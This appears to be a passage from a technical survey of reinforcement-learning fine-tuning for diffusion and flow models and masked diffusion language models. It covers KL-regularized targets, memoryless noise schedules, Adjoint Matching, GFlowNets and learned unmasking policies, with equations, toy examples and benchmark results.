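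Lin and colleagues adapted Flow-GRPO, AWM and DiffusionNFT to few-step versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the video model Wan2.1 in a shared codebase. The adaptation is necessary because a few-step model predicts the average velocity over a long interval, while the original losses require the velocity at a single point. For all three methods, using the average velocity directly in the original losses gave a lower best score on GenEval2, a newer version of the GenEval benchmark, than the adaptation did.

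Among methods that need only a score for each image, the DiffusionNFT variants generally reached high rewards in relatively few iterations, though an iteration sometimes took longer. This suggests that the forward-process signal helps even when sampling takes little compute. But when the reward is differentiable, passing its gradient directly into the generator worked best, which requires no policy gradient.

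*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) also describes forward-process methods as significantly faster than Flow-GRPO, but this is a summary of the earlier papers' results, not an independent test.

### The 2023 result in hindsight

In 2023, DDPO's many-step training clearly beat one-step training, but by 2026 one-step methods were faster than DDPO's successors. These results are compatible if the 2023 outcome depended mostly on how the one-step method used its rewards. Several findings support this explanation, though it is an inference.

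Reward-weighted regression and AWM both replace the finished image's likelihood with a denoising loss. *SHIFT* (2026) criticizes reward-weighted regression for this replacement, but AWM works well with it, so the replacement can't fully explain reward-weighted regression's earlier failure.

The sign of the weights is a more likely reason. DDPO, AWM and DiffusionNFT all push the model away from bad images, while reward-weighted regression does not. Zheng and colleagues identify this missing negative term as the method's weakness. DiffusionNFT also collapses without its negative term, which fits this explanation.

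The 2023 experiment therefore changed two things at once, comparing a many-step method with signed weights to a one-step method with nonnegative weights. The newer experiments use different models and rewards, so they don't isolate the effect of the sign either. A direct test would rerun the 2023 one-step method with signed advantages on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the same prompts and the same number of fresh images as DDPO.

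## Which output distribution does a KL penalty aim for under each framing?

With a KL penalty, the framing can change the distribution that training would reach given unlimited data and a perfect network. For a language model, penalizing each token leads to the same distribution as penalizing the whole answer. For diffusion and flow models, penalizing each denoising step usually leads to a different distribution from penalizing the finished image, because training doesn't control the initial noise.

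### The reward-tilted distribution

In the one-step framing, the whole output $x_0$ is one action. Training looks for the distribution $p$ that maximizes

$$J(p)=\mathbb E_{p}[r(x_0)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}).$$

To find it, define

$$p^*(x_0)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0)\,e^{r(x_0)/\beta},\qquad Z=\mathbb E_{p_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\big].$$

Taking the logarithm and solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(p^*/p_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into $J$ gives

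$$J(p)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and the divergence is zero only when $p=p^*$, so the reward-tilted distribution $p^*$ is the only maximizer. If one output's reward is higher than another's by $\beta$, tilting multiplies the odds of the first over the second by $e\approx2.72$. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the same reweighting to describe both guidance and reward tuning.

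Some methods depend on reaching this target exactly. If $\beta=1$ and the reward is $\log(q/p_{\text{ref}})$, where $q$ is the distribution of real images, the tilted distribution is $q$. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich et al., 2026) estimates this reward with a classifier that separates real from generated images, using the features of a pretrained image network. Training the image model SiT on this reward lowered its FID, which measures the distance between the feature statistics of generated and real images, from 9.38 to 2.62. The method can correct only differences that show up in the classifier's features.

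### Token penalties in language models

Because token log-probabilities add up, the divergence between two models' answers is a sum over tokens:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\big)\Big].$$

The right side is the total of the token penalties. Both framings therefore have the same objective and the same target, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$.

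The earlier two-token example confirms this. The reference picks A or B with equal probability for each token, only "AB" earns a reward of 1, and $\beta=0.5$. Tilting whole answers multiplies the weight of "AB" by $e^2\approx7.39$, so its probability becomes $7.39/(7.39+3)\approx0.71$. In the token framing, the best policy starts with A 81% of the time and follows it with B 88% of the time, which again gives "AB" a probability of 0.71. A is the more likely first token because answers that start with A have a higher average reward.

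The normalizer $Z(x)$ differs between prompts, and training can't make good prompts more common. This does no harm, because the aim is a good distribution of answers for each prompt.

### When the start is random noise

The many-step framing of a diffusion model treats the initial noise $x_T$, like the prompt, as part of a starting state that training doesn't control. But users want the right distribution of images over all values of $x_T$ together, not a separate distribution for each one.

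Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, worked out what a penalty on denoising paths does in this case. For a fixed $x_T$, the derivation above applies to the rest of the path. The best policy reweights the reference paths from that noise by $e^{r(x_0)/\beta}$ and divides by

$$Z(x_T)=\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\mid x_T\big].$$

Multiplying by the unchanged density of $x_T$ and integrating over everything except the finished image gives

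$$p_{\text{path}}(x_0)=p_{\text{ref}}(x_0)\,e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\;\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}\Big[\frac{1}{Z(x_T)}\;\Big|\;x_0\Big].$$

The first two factors are the tilted distribution, up to a constant, and the last factor is the error. This last factor is small for images that come mostly from promising noise, so they gain less probability than they should. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call the error the **initial value function bias** because $\beta\log Z(x_T)$ is the value of the starting state under the penalized objective.

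Suppose the noise takes one of two equally likely values. The first produces an output g with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, so g has probability 0.5 overall. Let $\beta=1$, and let $e^{r}$ be 3 for g and 1 for anything else. The tilted distribution gives g a probability of $1.5/(1.5+0.5)=0.75$.

With a path penalty, the first noise leads to g with probability $2.7/(2.7+0.1)=0.964$ and the second with probability $0.3/(0.3+0.9)=0.25$. The noises remain equally likely, so the overall probability of g is 0.607. To reach 0.75, the model would also have to start from the first noise more often.

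| Sampler and penalty | g from first noise | g from second noise | g overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Path penalty, fixed noise distribution | 0.964 | 0.25 | 0.607 |
| Path penalty, noise drawn 70:30 | 0.964 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Path penalty, output independent of noise | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Path penalty, deterministic sampler | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the reference always turns the first noise into g and never turns the second into g. Any change would produce an output that the reference gives zero probability for that noise, so the KL penalty would be infinite. The best policy is therefore the reference itself.

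The path penalty is too strict because it includes more than the change in outputs. It splits into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{paths})=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{outputs})+\mathbb E_{x_0\sim p_\theta}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\big)\big].$$

At the path penalty's optimum in the example, the divergence is 0.061 between paths and 0.023 between outputs. The remaining 0.038 comes from changing which noise leads to which output, which the path penalty also penalizes. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* makes the same criticism of penalties on the velocity.

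In practice, this bias can look like a penalty that is too strong. With two outputs, raising $e^r$ for g from 3 to about 9.4 would bring g's probability to 0.75 under the path penalty. With many outputs, each has its own error factor, so changing $\beta$ generally can't correct them all.

### The memoryless schedule

If the finished image is independent of $x_T$, every noise has the same $Z(x_T)$ and the error factor becomes a constant. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a sampler memoryless. It forgets its starting noise because it adds so much fresh noise along the way. For the flow models in earlier sections, with noise level $s$, their schedule is

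$$\sigma_s=\sqrt{\frac{2s}{1-s}},$$

which is *Flow-GRPO*'s schedule with $a=\sqrt2$. The added noise is infinite at the start, where $s=1$, and falls to zero at the finished image.

Beyler and Bach (2026), in *Weighted Adjoint Matching*, explain where this formula comes from. Many SDE samplers give the right distribution of $x_t$ at each noise level, but only the one given by this formula reverses the forward process exactly, including how $x_t$ at one noise level depends on $x_t$ at another. The forward process ends in noise that contains no information about the original image, so in the exact reversal the image contains no information about the noise it was generated from.

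Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' condition for independence allows more schedules than the formula. In continuous time, any schedule $a\sqrt{s/(1-s)}$ with $a>0$ satisfies it, because the noise is infinite at $s=1$. Real samplers must use a finite value there, so how close they come to independence depends on $a$. Suppose the reference produces a single pixel with a standard normal value, and fresh noise begins only at $s=0.9$, after the first of ten steps. The correlation between the starting noise and the finished pixel is then about 0.58 for $a=0.7$ and 0.11 for $a=\sqrt2$. If the reward is proportional to the pixel's value, a path penalty produces a fraction $1-\text{correlation}^2$ of the intended shift, which is 66% in the first case and 99% in the second.

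*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) reports a consistent result for guidance, which steers a sampler during generation without training it. For Gaussian outputs and a quadratic reward, schedules that aren't memoryless shift the mean too little and leave too much variance. Even a memoryless schedule isn't sufficient, because many guidance methods estimate the expectation $Z(x_t)$ from very few samples. In one case where exact tilting would reduce the variance to a third, a single-sample estimate reduces it to 14%, which concentrates the outputs too much around the reward's maximum.

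The schedule also determines how much a change in the network costs. From a formula by Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, one can derive the path penalty per unit of noise level:

$$\frac12\Big(\frac a2+\frac1a\Big)^2\,\frac{1-s}{s}\,\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\|^2.$$

The factor that contains $a$ is smallest at $a=\sqrt2$, where it equals 1. It rises to 1.58 at $a=0.7$ and grows without limit as $a$ approaches zero, which matches the infinite penalty for a deterministic sampler. The remaining weight, $(1-s)/s$, is also the weight that a strict bound on the log-likelihood requires. Forward-process methods usually use other weights for their velocity penalties, so those penalties only approximate a KL divergence.

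### Changing the sampler afterwards

Most users generate images with an ODE sampler, which is not memoryless because the initial noise fully determines the image. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that a model trained to the optimum under $\sigma_s=\sqrt{2s/(1-s)}$ still produces the tilted distribution with any amount of sampling noise, including none, which no other training schedule guarantees.

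This is because the second part of the path penalty is zero at the optimum, so the relation between noise and a finished image is the same as in the reference. Under the memoryless schedule, that relation is the ordinary forward process. The trained network is therefore exactly the flow model one would get from ordinary training on images from the tilted distribution. Its velocity matches the distribution of its noisy images, as the conversion between ODE and SDE samplers requires.

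With another value of $a$, the output can be independent of $x_T$ while the intermediate images still have the wrong distribution for this conversion. The model then reaches the target only with the sampler used in training. This may partly explain the losses that Sheng and colleagues measured when they switched from SDE to ODE sampling.

### Adjoint Matching

The schedule sets the target but doesn't provide a way to reach it. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' algorithm, **Adjoint Matching**, uses the reward's gradient, which indicates how to change an image to raise its score. It therefore requires a differentiable reward, such as a neural network that predicts human preferences.

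Each round starts by sampling a path with the memoryless schedule. The algorithm computes the gradient at the finished image, $g_0=\nabla r(x_0)/\beta$, and carries it back toward the noise:

$$g_t=\Big(\frac{\partial m_{\text{ref}}(x_t)}{\partial x_t}\Big)^{\!\top}g_{t-1},$$

where $m_{\text{ref}}(x_t)$ is the reference model's mean for the next image. The result $g_t$ estimates how a small change in $x_t$ would affect the final reward. The network then learns by least squares, with the loss

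$$\sum_t\Big\|\frac{2}{\sigma_s}(v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}})+\sigma_s\,g_t\Big\|^2,$$

whose terms are zero when $v_\theta=v_{\text{ref}}-\tfrac{\sigma_s^2}{2}g_t$. For a pixel at $s=0.5$, where $\sigma_s^2/2=1$, a reference velocity of 0.4 and a gradient of 0.2 give a new target velocity of 0.2. The lower velocity raises the pixel's value, and with it the reward.

Differentiating the full objective produces terms that contain derivatives of the change in the network. Adjoint Matching leaves these terms out because they average to zero at the optimum. Omitting them saves computation and can reduce noise, and the optimal policy is still the only critical point of the expected loss. In a one-dimensional test, training with the memoryless schedule reproduced the tilted distribution, while training with constant noise gave a biased one.

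### Learning the noise or selecting the outputs

A designer can also keep an ordinary schedule and train the distribution of the initial noise, so the noise becomes an action again. The ideal density is the original Gaussian multiplied by $Z(x_T)$ and rescaled. In the example, $Z$ is 2.8 for the first noise and 1.2 for the second, so the model should draw them in a 70:30 ratio. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues attribute this approach to Uehara and colleagues and to Tang, and object that it needs a second model for the noise.

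*Time-Reversed BSDEs for Accurate Gradient Estimation in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a Gaussian as that second model and trains its mean and width together with the denoising policy. In a one-dimensional test with two modes, this method outperformed Adjoint Matching when the tilt was strong. For images, $Z(x_T)$ may depend on the noise in ways too complicated for a single Gaussian to represent.

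*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) uses rejection sampling to tilt the distribution of finished outputs directly, without considering paths. The reference model generates images, and a rule based on reward selects which ones to keep for training. In the example, keeping every g and a third of the other outputs makes g $0.5/(0.5+0.167)=75\%$ of the training set. But a strong tilt requires discarding most of the samples, and the model still has to learn the selected distribution accurately.

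### Relaxing the schedule

Memoryless sampling needs many small steps because of its large early noise. *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (Shin, Shin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same target distribution but avoids the need for these steps. It replaces the reference process with a simpler memoryless one, in which carrying the gradient back only requires multiplying it by a known number. An extra term in the final reward corrects for the replacement. A fast ODE sampler can then generate the finished image, and the forward process supplies the noisy versions in a single step.

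Shin and colleagues prove that their method has the same optimum as Adjoint Matching, but not that training always reaches it. Adding noise directly to finished images gives the correct paths only at the optimum, and their estimate of the correction term is somewhat biased. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the method converged up to four times faster. After training on PickScore, it scored 23.16 on that measure, compared with 23.00 for Adjoint Matching.

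Guo and colleagues give up the exact target. They train with the ODE sampler and penalize the squared change in velocity, which stays finite where a KL penalty would be infinite. They also compute the gradient only for the last few steps. On FLUX.2-Klein, computing it for one step instead of all 20 cut the time per update from 345 seconds to 32.

Their tests on SiT suggest that the shorter gradient computation matters more than the deterministic sampler. With gradients computed over only the last 10 steps and the same penalty, SDE and ODE training took about the same time and scored 0.319 and 0.316, respectively, on HPSv2, the training reward. Using all 50 steps lowered the scores to 0.279 and 0.290.

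*Reward Score Matching* (2026) confirms that Adjoint Matching reaches the tilted distribution only with the memoryless schedule. The mathematical result is exact, but the evidence that the bias matters in practice is weaker. The 2026 comparisons on large image models report rewards and diversity, which don't determine whether the outputs follow the tilted distribution.

The tilted distribution may not be the best target. Beyler and Bach describe two equally common clusters of outputs in a plane, both centered on the horizontal axis, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The reward favors points close to the axis. With $\beta=1$, tilting gives the narrow cluster 61% of the probability and the wide one 39%, however far apart they are. If the clusters were kinds of animal and the reward concerned only brightness, tilting would make one animal rarer for no good reason.

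Their solution keeps the memoryless schedule but penalizes changes more heavily early in sampling, when the model determines the coarse features, so training raises the reward mostly by changing details. On Gaussian mixtures and images of handwritten digits, this gave a better trade-off between reward and balance than Adjoint Matching. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* instead adds a term based on a property of groups of finished images, such as their diversity. At equal reward, diversity was up to 29% higher than with KL-regularized baselines.

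### Several paths to the same object

Many reinforcement-learning methods use an **entropy bonus** instead of a KL penalty. It rewards the policy for keeping its choices random, in proportion to a coefficient $\alpha$. If transitions are deterministic, the start is fixed and the reward depends only on the finished object $x$, the best policy gives each path a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)/\alpha}$. All paths to the same object are equally likely, and adding them up gives

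$$p(x)\propto n(x)\,e^{r(x)/\alpha},$$

where $n(x)$ is the number of paths. Researchers in this area usually call $R(x)=e^{r(x)/\alpha}$ the reward, so the policy samples in proportion to the number of paths times the reward.

Suppose a generator builds collections by adding one item at a time. It can assemble {a, b, c} in six orders but {a, a, a} in only one. If these are the only allowed results and have equal rewards, the policy produces {a, b, c} 86% of the time and {a, a, a} 14% of the time. Molecule generators have the same problem when they can add fragments in different orders. Left-to-right text generators don't, because they can produce each token sequence in only one way.

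*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced **generative flow networks**, or GFlowNets, to remove this bias. A GFlowNet assigns an amount of flow to every transition. The flow into each intermediate state must equal the flow out of it, and the flow into each finished object must equal its reward $R(x)$. The policy picks each transition with probability proportional to its flow, so it produces each object with probability proportional to $R(x)$. In the example, each collection receives one unit of flow, and the unit for {a, b, c} is divided among its six paths, so each collection appears half the time.

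### The correction as a reward

*Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) shows that ordinary reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus can do the same if its rewards are modified. With $\alpha=1$, each step from $s$ to $s'$ earns an extra reward of $\log P_B(s\mid s')$, where the backward policy $P_B(s\mid s')$ gives the probability that $s'$ came from $s$.

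For the set {a, b, c}, a uniform backward policy removes one of the three items at random, then one of the remaining two, then the last. The extra rewards along any path sum to $\log\tfrac13+\log\tfrac12+\log1=-\log6$. This multiplies each path's weight by 1/6, so the six paths together have the weight that one path had before. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, extend the result to other values of $\alpha$, where the extra rewards become $\alpha\log P_B$, and to rewards spread over several steps.

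A common way to train GFlowNets, trajectory balance, minimizes

$$\Big(\log\frac{Z\prod_k P_F(s_{k+1}\mid s_k)}{R(x)\prod_k P_B(s_k\mid s_{k+1})}\Big)^2,$$

where $P_F$ is the policy and $Z$ is a learned estimate of the total reward. The loss is zero when the forward and backward descriptions of a path agree. Tiapkin and colleagues show that with fresh samples and a fixed backward policy, this is a policy gradient on the corrected rewards, with $\log Z$ as the baseline.

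Reinforcement learning had done badly on these problems in earlier comparisons, but Tiapkin and colleagues point out that those runs used no correction and different entropy coefficients. With the correction, the standard algorithm Munchausen DQN converged faster than three GFlowNet methods on grid problems when all four used a uniform backward policy. It also found a larger number of distinct high-reward molecules. With a learned backward policy, one GFlowNet method sometimes did better on the grids.

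### Why a KL penalty avoids the path-count bias

A KL penalty toward a reference over paths doesn't need this correction if the start is fixed. The derivation for whole outputs then applies to whole paths, so the best policy gives a path $\tau$ to $x$ the probability $p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}/Z$. Adding up all paths to $x$ gives

$$\sum_{\tau\to x}\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z},$$

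which is the reward-tilted distribution. The number of paths matters only through how often the reference already produces the object. If the reference produces {a, b, c} and {a, a, a} equally often, the six paths to the first might have a probability of 1/12 each and the single path to the second 1/2. Equal rewards leave both collections at 1/2.

An entropy bonus is the special case of a KL penalty in which the reference makes all complete paths equally likely. Six paths lead to {a, b, c}, so this reference produces it six times as often as an object with only one path, and reweighting by equal rewards preserves the imbalance. The GFlowNet correction instead uses a reference that gives each finished object the same total weight, however many paths lead to it.

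The same argument applies to a string that a language model can write with different token sequences, or a text that a diffusion language model can unmask in different orders from the same masked start. So for images, the bias comes from keeping the distribution of $x_T$ fixed when the finished image still depends on $x_T$. Having many denoising paths to the same image causes no bias by itself.

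## What is the decision process when text is generated by unmasking?

A masked diffusion language model starts with an answer that is all masks and fills in some positions at each step. As with images, the probability of the finished answer is hard to compute, so training methods have to approximate it or work with single steps. Unlike left-to-right generation, unmasking also leaves open the order of filling, which can be a fixed rule of the sampler or an action that training adjusts.

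### How unmasking works

The forward process replaces random tokens of a finished answer $x_0$ with masks until only masks remain. The network learns to predict the missing tokens from the prompt $c$ and the visible tokens. Generation starts from $x_T$, a row of $L$ masks. At each step, the network outputs a separate distribution for every masked position. The sampler draws tokens, keeps those at a chosen set of positions $U_t$, and leaves the other positions masked. In the standard version, kept tokens never change.

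Choosing positions at random would match the training procedure, but Raajesh, Shah and colleagues (2026) note in *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* that choosing the positions where the network is most confident often works much better. Many samplers also divide the answer into blocks, for example of 32 tokens, and finish each block before starting the next.

Filling several positions at once saves steps but can produce tokens that don't fit together. Suppose a two-token answer should be "AA" or "BB", equally often, and the network has learned this perfectly. If the sampler fills one position at a time, the second token always matches the first, and "AA" has probability 1/2. If it fills both at once, it draws each token independently, so "AA", "AB", "BA" and "BB" each have probability 1/4.

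### Why neither standard framing carries over

The probability of an answer is a sum over all the ways of filling it in:

$$p_\theta(x_0\mid c)=\sum_{x_1,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c).$$

Three tokens filled one at a time have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. If the sampler can also fill several at once, there are 13 schedules: the same 6, another 6 that take two steps, and 1 that fills all three together. A 128-token answer filled two tokens at a time, without blocks, has about $10^{196}$. (All answers of the same length have equally many schedules, so path-count bias doesn't arise here.)

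The one-step framing needs this sum. The token framing needs the probability of each token given everything to its left, which the sampler never uses. A single unmasking step is easier, because its log-probability splits into two parts:

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\log p(U_t\mid x_t,c)+\sum_{i\in U_t}\log p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_t,c).$$

The first part covers the choice of positions, and the second covers the choice of tokens. A left-to-right model computes all the token probabilities of an answer in one pass, but an unmasking model needs a new pass for every step because the visible text changes. Generation often takes hundreds of steps, so the unmasking model needs much more computation.

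### The one-pass approximation

The 2025 method d1 uses only one pass. As Oba, Furuta and Okazaki (2026), in *Diffusion-State Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, describe it, d1 masks the whole answer and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log\tilde p_\theta(x_0\mid c)=\mathbb E_{\tilde c}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_T,\tilde c)\Big],$$

where $\tilde c$ is the prompt with some of its tokens randomly masked. Its training algorithm, diffu-GRPO, uses this estimate in importance ratios.

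The formula computes each answer's probability as if the sampler had filled in all the tokens in one step. In the example, it gives "AA" and "AB" a probability of 1/4 each, although filling in one token at a time never produces "AB". It therefore leaves out the dependence between tokens that puzzles and calculations require.

### The whole answer as one action

A better estimate hides a random part of the answer and measures how well the network restores it. This is the ELBO:

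$$\mathcal L_\theta(x_0\mid c)=\mathbb E_{m}\Big[\frac Lm\sum_{i\ \text{masked}}\log p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_{(m)},c)\Big],$$

where $m$ is a random number from 1 to $L$ and $x_{(m)}$ is the answer with $m$ randomly chosen tokens masked. For "AA", masking both tokens gives 2 log(1/2) = −1.39, and masking one gives 0 because the other token determines it. The average is −0.69, or log(1/2), the exact value for one-at-a-time filling.

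In general, the ELBO is the average log-probability of the answer over random one-at-a-time orders, which cannot exceed the log of the average probability. It is therefore a lower bound for a sampler that follows such orders, but not for every sampler. For example, filling both positions at once gives "AA" a probability of 1/4, below the ELBO's 1/2. Confidence-based samplers don't follow random orders either, so for them the ELBO is an approximation with an unknown error.

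Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, use the ELBO for the whole answer, much as forward-process methods do for images. Their method, ESPO, computes one importance ratio per answer and, like GSPO, normalizes it by length:

$$\rho=\exp\Big(\frac{\mathcal L_\theta(x_0\mid c)-\mathcal L_{\text{old}}(x_0\mid c)}{L}\Big).$$

Earlier methods split the ELBO into one term per token and used each term to compute that token's ratio. But each term averages the token's log-probability over many maskings, so it isn't the probability of any decision the sampler makes.

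Ou and colleagues tested both choices on Sudoku. With the one-pass estimate, the model didn't learn effectively with either token ratios or whole-answer ratios. With the ELBO, token ratios improved reward at first, but training then collapsed. Whole-answer ratios with the ELBO trained stably and reached the highest reward.

They then trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, separately for each task. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over answer lengths of 128, 256 and 512 tokens. The comparison method wd1 also uses a one-pass estimate.

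| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.9 | 37.0 | 18.7 | 15.7 |
| d1 | 78.0 | 37.7 | 33.9 | 22.2 |
| wd1 | 80.1 | 36.9 | 48.3 | 23.1 |
| ESPO | 82.0 | 39.5 | 81.0 | 86.0 |

The large gains are on the two puzzles, where the tokens must satisfy shared constraints. ESPO estimates each ELBO from two random maskings. Using more would be practical because generation takes most of the compute. Raising the number from one to four increased training time by 61%.

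Lowering a lower bound on the probability of a bad answer doesn't guarantee that the probability itself falls, so *SPG* (2025) also uses an upper bound. *GDSD* (2026) warns that the bias of ELBO estimates can make training collapse. But these estimates do work at larger scale, and *LLaDA2.1* (2026) uses one that it computes block by block.

### Partly masked text as the state

*Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (Kunde, Doudi and colleagues, 2026) treats generation as a many-step decision process, where the state includes the partly masked answer $x_t$ and the action is $x_{t-1}$. As with images, the policy gradient is then an exact sum over steps. In practice, the method drops the term for the choice of positions, which is correct only if that choice doesn't depend on the trained parameters, as it does with confidence-based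 filling.

To save computation, the method trains only on the steps where the network's predictions have the highest entropy. The error from leaving out a step is at most proportional to that step's entropy, so skipping steps with nearly certain predictions adds little error. On Sudoku, the network learned faster from the high-entropy steps than from evenly spaced or random ones.

The method also gives each step its own advantage. It fills all the remaining masks in $x_t$ with the most likely tokens, scores this quick completion $\hat x_0(x_t)$, and computes

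$$\hat A_t=r(x_0)+\lambda_t\big(r(x_0)-r(\hat x_0(x_t))\big),$$

from which it subtracts the group average. With $\lambda_t=0.5$, a correct answer contributes 1.5 at a state where the quick completion fails and 1 where it succeeds, so training concentrates on the part of generation where the answer was still open.

The quick completion is only a baseline, so a bad guess adds noise but no bias. However, $r(x_0)$ still includes the randomness of all later steps, so the formula doesn't isolate what one step contributed.

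Stepwise advantages raised LLaDA's average accuracy across the three answer lengths from 72.5% to 77.4% on Countdown and from 92.0% to 93.8% on Sudoku. Average accuracy also rose from 37.4% to 39.4% on the HumanEval programming test, but fell from 82.7% to 81.0% on GSM8K. The extra signal seems most useful when an early mistake can make the rest of the answer impossible.

### Branching from intermediate states

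Oba and colleagues' method, DiSPO, trains on quick completions. It picks a partly masked state from a normal run and uses the network's stored predictions to fill all the remaining masks in two ways. Each completion's advantage is its reward minus the average of the two rewards, and the update applies only to the newly filled tokens. If one completion is correct and the other isn't, the advantages are +1/2 and −1/2. Both completions share the same visible text, so the difference must come from the newly filled tokens.

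DiSPO adds this loss to that of an existing method. Added to diffu-GRPO, with the same number of full generation runs and updates, it raised LLaDA's average accuracy from 14.1% to 31.4% on Sudoku and from 33.9% to 53.9% on Countdown. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points on GSM8K and 1.3 points on MATH-500. Added to SPG, it raised Sudoku accuracy from 26.2% to 43.5% and the other three scores by about one point each.

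The budgets aren't fully equal, because DiSPO scores more answers and ran at about 0.4 times the baseline's speed. On Sudoku, DiSPO still overtook diffu-GRPO within the same training time.

DiSPO also optimizes a somewhat different objective, because its added loss is based on filling the remaining masks in one step, while the sampler normally fills them over many. Suppose "AA" and "BB" both earn a reward of 1 in the two-token example. Filling one mask at a time already succeeds every time, but filling both at once succeeds only half the time. One-step filling can become reliable only by always choosing the same letter, so the added loss could reduce variety without increasing the reward under normal sampling. The difference between the objectives shrinks when few masks remain, which may help explain why late states worked best in Oba and colleagues' tests.

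### Discrete flows

Discrete flow models generalize masked diffusion. They can start from tokens other than masks and can change a token more than once. In *dFlowGRPO* (Wan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), each denoising step is an action with its own importance ratio, and all steps share the answer's advantage. For a masked model, the step ratio is

$$\rho_t=\prod_{i\in U_t}\frac{p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_0^i\mid x_t,c)}.$$

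In other flows, the probability of a token's next value is an average over the final tokens it might become. The method estimates this average from 24 samples. With a single sample, the estimate no longer depends on the next state, and training needed 4,100 updates instead of 2,300 to reach about the same PickScore.

Wan and colleagues tested the method mostly on images, using FUDOKI, a model that represents both pictures and text as discrete tokens. Training raised its GenEval score from 61% to 93%, close to the 95% that Flow-GRPO reached with a continuous model. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions with pictures, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 81.1%. Two versions of d1's one-pass method collapsed on FUDOKI, but this is weak evidence about text models, because the one-pass formula assumes a fully masked start and FUDOKI doesn't have one.

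### When the order is an action

If a network's predictions were perfect, filling in one token at a time would give the same distribution of answers in every order. Real predictions are better in some orders than in others. *Improving Discrete Diffusion Unmasking Policies Beyond Explicit Reference Policies* (Hong, An and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a puzzle with two houses, where the clues are that Robert lives in the first house and that Tom likes pizza. A model that starts with the name for the first house can copy it from the clues, but one that starts with the second house has to work out the answer first.

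Suppose one unmasking order leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and another 50%, and the sampler uses both equally often. Always choosing the better order raises accuracy from 70% to 90% without changing any token prediction. A policy gradient that contains only token probabilities cannot produce this improvement.

Hong and colleagues freeze the language model and train a separate policy to choose the next position to unmask. The transition rule, which was trivial copying in earlier framings, now includes the token predictor. They first checked that better orders exist by always taking the most likely token and varying only the order. When they tried ten orders per GSM8K question, at least one gave the correct answer for more than 92% of questions, clearly above the accuracy of the usual most-confident-first rule. This doesn't show that a policy can recognize a good order in advance,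 but on Sudoku their learned policy improved on the most-confident-first rule by 11.2% and on random order by 20.1%.

Jazbec, Olausson and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models*, let the policy choose how many positions to fill at each step as well as which ones, so it also controls the horizon, or number of steps. Their policy is less than 0.01% of the language model's size and receives the model's confidence at each position, which positions are still masked, and the step number. It makes a separate yes-or-no choice for every position, so the probability of its choices can be computed exactly, without an ELBO. The reward is correctness multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the number of steps grows. When they instead subtracted a penalty for each step, the policy learned to fill every position at once, usually incorrectly.

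With blocks of 32 tokens, the learned policy only matched Fast-dLLM, a simple rule that fills every position above a confidence threshold. Without blocks, it did better than the simple rules, solving about 50% of GSM8K problems at about 12 steps per answer, while they solved at most 30%. With more steps, however, it was less accurate than the policy trained with blocks, even though it could in principle have learned to work in blocks on its own. Adding examples of block-wise filling to its training nearly closed that gap.

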